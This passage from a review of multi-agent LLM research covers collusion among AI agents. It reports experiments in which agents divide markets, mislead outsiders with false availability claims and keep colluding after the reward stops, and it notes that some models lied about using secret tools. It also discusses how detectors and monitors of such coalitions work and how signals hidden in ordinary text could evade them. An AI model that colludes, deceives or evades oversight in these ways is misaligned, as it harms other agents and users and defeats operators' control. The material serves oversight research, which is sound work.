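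Ye and colleagues also varied the description of the game (neutral, moral or in terms of risk) and the format of the history (a table or a narrative, with or without statistics). The largest changes in cooperation, in percentage points, were:

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
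| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 (n.s.) | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 (n.s.) | 13.8 (n.s.) | 1.0 (n.s.) |

(Changes marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.)

Testing a prompt only against fixed opponents can understate its effect. Changing GPT-5.2's persona from a paragraph to a list shifted its cooperation by an average of 27 points against four fixed strategies, but by 75 points against a copy of itself. Claude and Gemini were also more sensitive to the format when playing copies of themselves, while DeepSeek was slightly less sensitive.

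The format of a persona can even determine whether a model exploits a cooperator. In the team's earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 played an opponent that always cooperated. It earned 2.00 more points per round when its persona was written as a table than as a paragraph, although both versions included an instruction to look for exploitable patterns. Defecting against such an opponent earns exactly 2 points more than cooperating, so the model almost always defected with the table and almost always cooperated with the paragraph.

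In the belief-tracking experiment, the model defected once it had identified a cooperator, but the experiment used only one model and one prompt, so the result might not hold for others. GPT-5.2 had the same kind of evidence about its opponent and was explicitly told to look for weaknesses, but whether it acted on them depended on how the text was laid out.

The history's format had a small effect, but every version contained all previous rounds, so operators should not assume that other choices about memory are harmless. Showing only the last ten rounds can hide how a conflict began, and the strategic lessons in Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment cut payoffs by more than a quarter.

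The main findings differ greatly in how widely researchers have tested them:

| Finding | Models | Prompts and settings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning leads to greedy play | Held in several families | Held in three games |
| Models can often tell from code whether a program will cooperate | Held for the best of 12 models | Held with names removed from the code |
| The format of a persona changes cooperation | Held in four models, by 8 to 78 points | Tested in one game with fixed payoffs |
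| A shaper can exploit an ordinary learner | One small model | Held with different layouts and action labels |
| Advantage Alignment resists exploitation | Worked with Qwen 2.5, failed with Olmo 3 | Held in three games, but sensitive to the answer format |
| Identifying a cooperator leads to defection | One model | One prompt |

The results about training and reading code are the most reliable. A claim that a certain model is cooperative, vengeful or easy to exploit is much less reliable unless it has held across several versions of the prompt. An operator should therefore test an agent with the exact prompt it will use, and test it again after any change to the prompt, even to its layout.

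### Outsiders facing a coalition

Nearly all of these experiments involve one opponent at a time. Few experiments seem to test how language-model agents defend themselves against a coalition, although researchers have built suitable environments. Nakamura and colleagues instructed some coalitions to mislead outsiders about which tasks they planned to take, while keeping their public messages plausible. Their regret measure shows how much outsiders lose, but not whether the outsiders noticed the coalition or tried to resist it.

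*ORBIT* (2026) places secret coalitions in teams of up to ten agents that run a hospital or divide up software tasks. Most of its defensive prompt tells agents not to collude. Only the last instruction, to report other agents' attempts to set up side channels or coordinate deception, tells agents outside a coalition how to respond to one.

Other work uses the word "coalition" for something harmless. Madmoun and Lahlou tested groups of four models in a stag hunt, a game in which everyone gains if all cooperate and nobody has a reason to exploit an outsider. Without messages, groups made up of two pairs of related models cooperated 52% of the time, while groups of four unrelated models never did.

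Success against a single exploiter may not carry over to a coalition. An outsider playing one of the Southampton helpers sees only a player that always defects. To recognise the group, it must also see how the helpers treat their leader, which a language-model agent could do if its prompt included the other players' matches. Choosing a response would still be difficult. Retaliation works by making exploitation unprofitable, but the helpers were already sacrificing points, and their leader may never have defected first against the outsider.

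## Deciding when to act and breaking up collusion

An operator can do more about a coalition than an outsider can, since it can fine agents, remove them, close their channels or change what they earn. But each of these measures does harm if the agents are innocent, so the operator has to decide how much evidence it needs before using one.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 episodes are collusive, and that a detector has a recall of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It raises about 9 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so an alarm is right 48% of the time. With a recall of 45%, which Mohsin and Rahman's best probe for the decision to collude reached on committees, an alarm is right 31% of the time. The answer changes a great deal with how common collusion is:

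| Collusive episodes per 1,000 | Alarms that are right, recall 93% | Alarms that are right, recall 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 4% |
| 10 | 48% | 31% |
| 100 | 91% | 83% |

Operators rarely know which row of the table applies to their system. When collusion is rare, reducing false alarms helps more than raising recall. With 10 collusive episodes in 1,000 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, even the weaker detector's alarms would be correct 82% of the time. However, using a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms usually lowers recall too.

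### Choosing a response from the cost of each error

Whether 48% is enough depends on what the operator plans to do. Take these illustrative costs per episode, with the harm from ignored collusion set at 100:

| Response | Cost if the agents are colluding | Cost if they are innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Investigate while they keep working | 40 | 2 |
| Restrict what they can do | 15 | 20 |
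| Exclude them | 0 | 100 |

If p is the probability that the agents are colluding, a harsher response is better than a milder one when

p / (1 − p) > extra cost if innocent / extra harm prevented if colluding.

Restricting the agents instead of investigating them does 18 more units of harm if they are innocent and prevents 25 more if they are colluding. Restricting is therefore better when the odds of collusion are above 18/25, which means p is above 42%. By the same calculation, investigating is better than doing nothing once p passes 3%, and excluding is better than restricting once it passes 84%. With these figures, an alarm from the stronger detector justifies a restriction, but one from the weaker detector justifies only an investigation.

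A second alarm could justify exclusion. If another detector with the same error rates also flagged the episode, and the two detectors' errors were independent, the probability of collusion would rise from 48% to 99%, or from 31% to 95% for the weaker pair. Two activation probes probably would not err independently, because honest private cooperation could trigger both. A different kind of evidence, such as the agents' bids or regret, would be a better check.

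The operator also loses from the collusion it misses. Over 1,000 episodes, 10 of them collusive, doing nothing leads to a loss of 1,000. Using the stronger detector and restricting whatever it flags reduces the loss to about 410. Using the weaker one and investigating what it flags reduces it to about 750, mostly from missed episodes. A preventive measure that stopped all collusion without a detector would be better than either if the loss from using it were less than about 0.4 per episode.

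*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recommends a similar escalation, with closer scrutiny after a weak signal, restricted communication after a stronger one, and sanctions only when confidence is high. It also divides exclusion into three degrees. An operator can keep an agent away from valuable transactions, remove it for a fixed period, or ban it permanently.

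### Prohibitions and enforced sanctions

The easiest preventive measure is to tell agents not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written prohibition with enforced sanctions in a simulated market. Two firms run by language models sell the same two products. Every round, each firm decides how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as its total output rises. One firm has lower costs for the first product, and the other has lower costs for the second.

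The firms can collude by dividing the market, so that each leaves one product mostly to the other. The study scored this from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), based on how much more the firms specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than in the competitive equilibrium. It ran six pairings of models 15 times each under three conditions:

- no rule against collusion;
- a written prohibition in each firm's prompt;
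- published rules with automatic sanctions.

In the last condition, a program without a language model checked the firms' output for signs of market division. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and could finally suspend it. Firms could regain good standing by returning to competitive production.

| | No rule | Prohibition | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
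| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe market division | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The prohibition had no reliable effect. It lowered Grok-4 Fast's average score from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60. Sanctions lowered the score in all six pairings, but the threat alone was not enough, as the program imposed 427 fines and acted against firms in 81 of the 90 runs.

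#### How large a fine must be

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for deterrence:

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is here the chance that collusion leads to a sanction, S is the cost of the sanction and Δπ is the gain from colluding. With the demand and costs of the earlier study they replicate, a firm earns about 1,444 a round under competition and could earn 1,800 by dividing the market perfectly, a gain of 356. A fine of 35% of the higher profit is 630, so it deters the firm only if it follows at least 56% of the time. A fine of 100% needs to follow only 20% of the time.

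False alarms weaken deterrence because honest agents are sometimes fined too. If f is the false-alarm rate, the condition for deterrence becomes (p − f)S ≥ Δπ. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the fine must be at least 1.1 times the gain if the detector has 93% recall, and at least 2.3 times the gain if it has 45% recall.

These calculations assume that agents respond to expected costs, as simple learning algorithms seem to do. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning sellers colluded less as the penalty for above-average prices rose, and hardly at all when it was large. A fine would not deter the Southampton helpers, which were already giving up their own points, so the operator would have to penalise their leader.

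#### Whether customers gained

The sanctions reduced the pattern they penalised, but this may not have helped customers. In the earlier study by Lin and colleagues, firms often ended up making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. Under the scoring rules, this would be severe market division. Yet total output of each product would be 85 units instead of the competitive 73, and its price would be 57.50 instead of 63.33. Each firm would also earn slightly less than under competition, so this would not be collusion under the payoff definition.

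Profits in the newer study also give little sign that the firms gained. Without any rule, a pair's total profit was what two competing firms would earn in about 28 rounds, while the matches in the study by Lin and colleagues lasted 50. The experiment is good evidence that enforcement changes behaviour more than a prohibition does, but weaker evidence that enforcement prevents harm. An operator that copies it should base sanctions on prices or customers' losses as well as on market shares.

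### Collusion that outlasts its incentive

The firms faced sanctions from the beginning. An operator that discovers existing collusion has a different problem, because removing the original incentive may not stop it. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested this with pairs of language-model agents that check each other's work. In each episode:

1. Each agent tests a short computer program and records whether it has a bug.
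2. The agents exchange two short messages each about what they found.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work.

An agent may accept only after reading its partner's complete log. But the logs are at least 2,000 characters long and a message can hold only 200, so an agent that follows this rule must always reject. An agent earns 10 points if its own verdict is correct and another 10 if its partner's verdict on it is correct. When both have done their work properly, each agent earns 20 points if both accept and nothing if both reject. An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept.

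Cahyono let pairs play until they had both accepted twice, saved their histories, and then resumed each history under different conditions. The experiment used 15 histories from each of three models. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop the reward without telling the agents | 78% | 100% | 100% |
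| Stop the reward and tell them | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Deduct 10 points for accepting, without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Deduct 10 points and name the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Stop the reward and replace one agent | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Keep the reward and replace one agent | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Stop the reward and clear both memories | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Keep the reward and clear both memories | 12% | 79% | 16% |

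Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the collusion. Agents kept colluding after the reward stopped. One DeepSeek agent wrote, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept."

Cahyono took histories from before the collusion, which were mostly rejections, and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on summaries. The agents accepted almost immediately, so they were not just repeating their earlier behavior.

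#### Why the penalty failed

The penalty was too small to be a fair test of fines. When both agents had done their work correctly, each still earned 10 points after the deduction if both accepted, and nothing if both rejected. Whatever its partner did, an agent neither gained nor lost by accepting. A penalty between 10 and 20 points would have created a prisoner's dilemma, and one above 20 would have removed the pair's joint gain as well.

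The same penalty worked better when a message explained it. GPT-6-Luna's collusion fell in all 15 histories, but the other two models still colluded in more than 80% of episodes. An operator that penalises an agent should therefore explain what the agent did wrong, but should not assume that the agent will stop.

#### Replacing one member

Replacing one agent stopped joint acceptance while the reward was off, but only because the new agent always rejected. The remaining colluder still accepted its partner's work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. Telling GPT-6-Luna that its partner was new made no difference.

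If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept too. Among GPT-6-Luna pairs, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with one old colluder, compared with 2 of 15 runs with two new agents. For Gemini pairs, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always colluded again in both cases.

Collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs even when the replacement agent used a different model. The newcomer's model affected how quickly and how often collusion returned. When the remaining agent was GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned in 12 of 15 runs with a DeepSeek newcomer and in 6 of 15 with a Gemini newcomer.

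#### Clearing memory

Clearing both agents' memories worked in every history once the reward had stopped. Clearing only part of them was much less reliable:

| What the agents lost | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past messages | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons for earlier verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |

An operator cannot tell in advance which part matters for its model, so a full reset is safer, but it also destroys any useful knowledge the agents have gained. Letting old memories expire may be a compromise. In a small test with GPT-6-Luna, agents that remembered only their last five episodes colluded in 24% of the first five episodes after the reward stopped and in none of the next five. Agents with a full memory colluded in 72% of episodes throughout.

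#### Repairing the cause

The agents began to collude because they could not follow the rule and still earn the reward. Cahyono removed this conflict by letting them send complete logs, and made one agent's work faulty to see whether the other would notice. Colluding agents accepted the faulty work in 2 of 135 cases, and agents with cleared memories never accepted it. The change required neither a detector nor clearing the colluding agents' memories.

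This test measures something slightly different from the others. It shows that colluders reject bad work when they can see the evidence, but not that they would refuse a summary if the channel failed again. The cause was also easy to find because it was part of the experiment's design.

#### How serious the misconduct was

These agents may have been less devious than the word "collusion" suggests. Cahyono considers the first acceptances a reasonable adaptation to an impossible rule and sees only their persistence as a problem. In a further test, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether they had received the complete log. A truthful "no" lost their partner 10 points, but none of the 60 answers from colluding agents was false. When their partner admitted that its work might be wrong, they accepted it in only 2 of 27 cases.

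Collusion was less persistent when GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of testing programs. Telling them that the reward had stopped reduced collusion to 1 episode in 25. That test used only five histories, but it suggests that an operator should try a simple notice before erasing anything.

### Opening private channels and checking claims

Operators can also interfere with what agents tell one another. Nakamura and colleagues tested two such countermeasures. In the first, they told two agents in a software team to maximise their joint reward and gave them a private channel. A monitor running the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, read the channel and posted any coordination between them to the public message board.

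Across 40 paired runs, the monitor reduced the coalition advantage (the gap between the outsiders' average regret and the coalition's) from 3.80 to 0.42. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction was wide, from 0.71 to 6.06. Some of this reduction may have come from outsiders making better choices once they knew the coalition's plans, even if the colluders did not change theirs.

The monitor was told to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, whether or not it might hurt anyone. It would therefore flag two honest agents that were only trying to avoid duplicating work. The experiment did not measure such false alarms, but they should do little harm here because the only result is that the rest of the team sees the messages. They would do far more harm if the same monitor were used to decide which agents to exclude. Publishing messages also does not stop agents from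 hiding signals in ordinary text or coordinating through their actions.

The second countermeasure dealt with false claims. In a meeting-scheduling task, colluding agents repeatedly told the others that a certain agent was unavailable. Nakamura and colleagues showed every agent a record of that agent's true availability, which the colluders could not change. Agents believed the lie in 8 of 40 cases without the record and in none of 40 with it, although the colluders sent about as many false messages as before.

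An operator can check claims against a record without knowing who is colluding, or even that anyone is. But this works only for claims that a trusted record can settle. The experiment also gave the agents the record directly, and agents that had to look it up might not do so.

Nakamura and colleagues also recommend closer checks on powerful agents, such as the one that controlled hospital supplies in their simulations. This would limit the harm from a coalition without restricting every agent equally.

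### Leniency, identity and intent

Competition authorities have long had to break up cartels whose members keep their agreements secret. One of their main tools is leniency, which rewards the first member to confess. In 2016, the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers €2.93 billion but gave MAN full immunity for revealing the cartel, sparing it a fine of about €1.2 billion.

Idowu and colleagues suggest giving similar immunity to the first agent that reports a collusive arrangement, with smaller benefits for later reports. They also describe Banerjee's proposal for pricing algorithms. If one seller cuts its price and the others retaliate, the platform would compensate the first seller for its losses. This promise removes the threat of losses that keeps prices high, and in theory the platform never has to pay.

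*Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes requiring every agent to make a deposit when it joins and using these deposits to pay agents that report collusion. Suppose colluding earns each of two agents 10 points, each has deposited 15, and an agent that exposes its partner receives the partner's deposit. Reporting then earns 15 points, compared with 10 for continuing to collude, so each agent has a reason to report first. But if one company owns both agents, the deposit only moves between its own accounts and the incentive disappears.

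Rewards can also encourage false reports. Agents might accuse innocent rivals, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the money. The operator therefore has to verify each report. Idowu and colleagues point out that this is harder with agents than with people, who can hand over emails and other documents.

#### When agents can change identity

A ban or a bad reputation matters only if it follows the agent. Idowu and colleagues note that a developer can copy an agent, restart it or change its parameters slightly, and present it as new. Nobody has settled how much an agent must change to count as a different one. People can use false identities too, as Slany and Kienreich did when they entered a secret ally under an invented student's name.

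Holding the company or person behind the agent responsible would avoid part of this problem, if the operator can verify who that is. Deposits also help, because each new identity requires another deposit.

#### When nobody intended to collude

Agents that collude tacitly may have no concept of collusion, and so be unable to recognise or confess it. Idowu and colleagues therefore argue that reporting systems should not depend on agents being aware of wrongdoing.

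Asking agents about a specific fact may work better than asking them to confess. The GPT-6-Luna agents that told the auditor they had not received a complete log could say so without deciding whether they were colluding. Such questions are not a reliable safeguard, though, because some models lied about using secret tools when Zeng and Rudzicz asked them.

Even if the harm is clear, the operator may not know which agent to hold responsible. In Lee's markets, the sellers that kept prices high often earned less than the sellers that followed them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* seeks to fund, among other projects, tools for tracing a failure to particular agents or interactions. The operator can repair a rule or a reward without knowing which agent is responsible, which is another reason to try that before punishing any of them.

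### Making collusion harder to sustain

Changing the rules of the interaction can prevent collusion without identifying a culprit. Foxabbott and colleagues report theoretical and experimental support for three such changes.

Some changes hinder collusion by hiding information. Sellers that keep prices high through retaliation need to notice when a rival cuts its price. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can secretly bid less than it promised and win the contract before the others can react. Idowu and colleagues suggest similar rules for agents, such as delaying reports of what others did or publishing only averages. The European Commission took this approach when it suspected that container shipping companies were using public announcements to signal price increases. It had them stop publishing the announcements and did not fine them.

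Hiding information is not always enough. In Courthoud's simulations, pricing algorithms kept prices high even when they could not see their rivals' past prices.

Other changes break up stable groups by bringing in new agents, changing partners or combining different models. The evidence that they work is mixed. In Cahyono's experiments, agents often drew newcomers from other models into collusion while the reward continued. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that pairs of different models divided the market about as much as pairs running the same model. In Lee's experiments, the market that was most profitable for sellers combined two models. Changing the agents seems to help little if their incentives stay the same.

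These rules can also interfere with honest work and other safeguards. An agent that cannot send free-form messages may be unable to warn anyone about a coalition, and one that sees only delayed averages may not notice that it is being exploited. Hiding agents' identities from each other makes lasting partnerships harder to form, but the operator still needs a private record of those identities to enforce bans.
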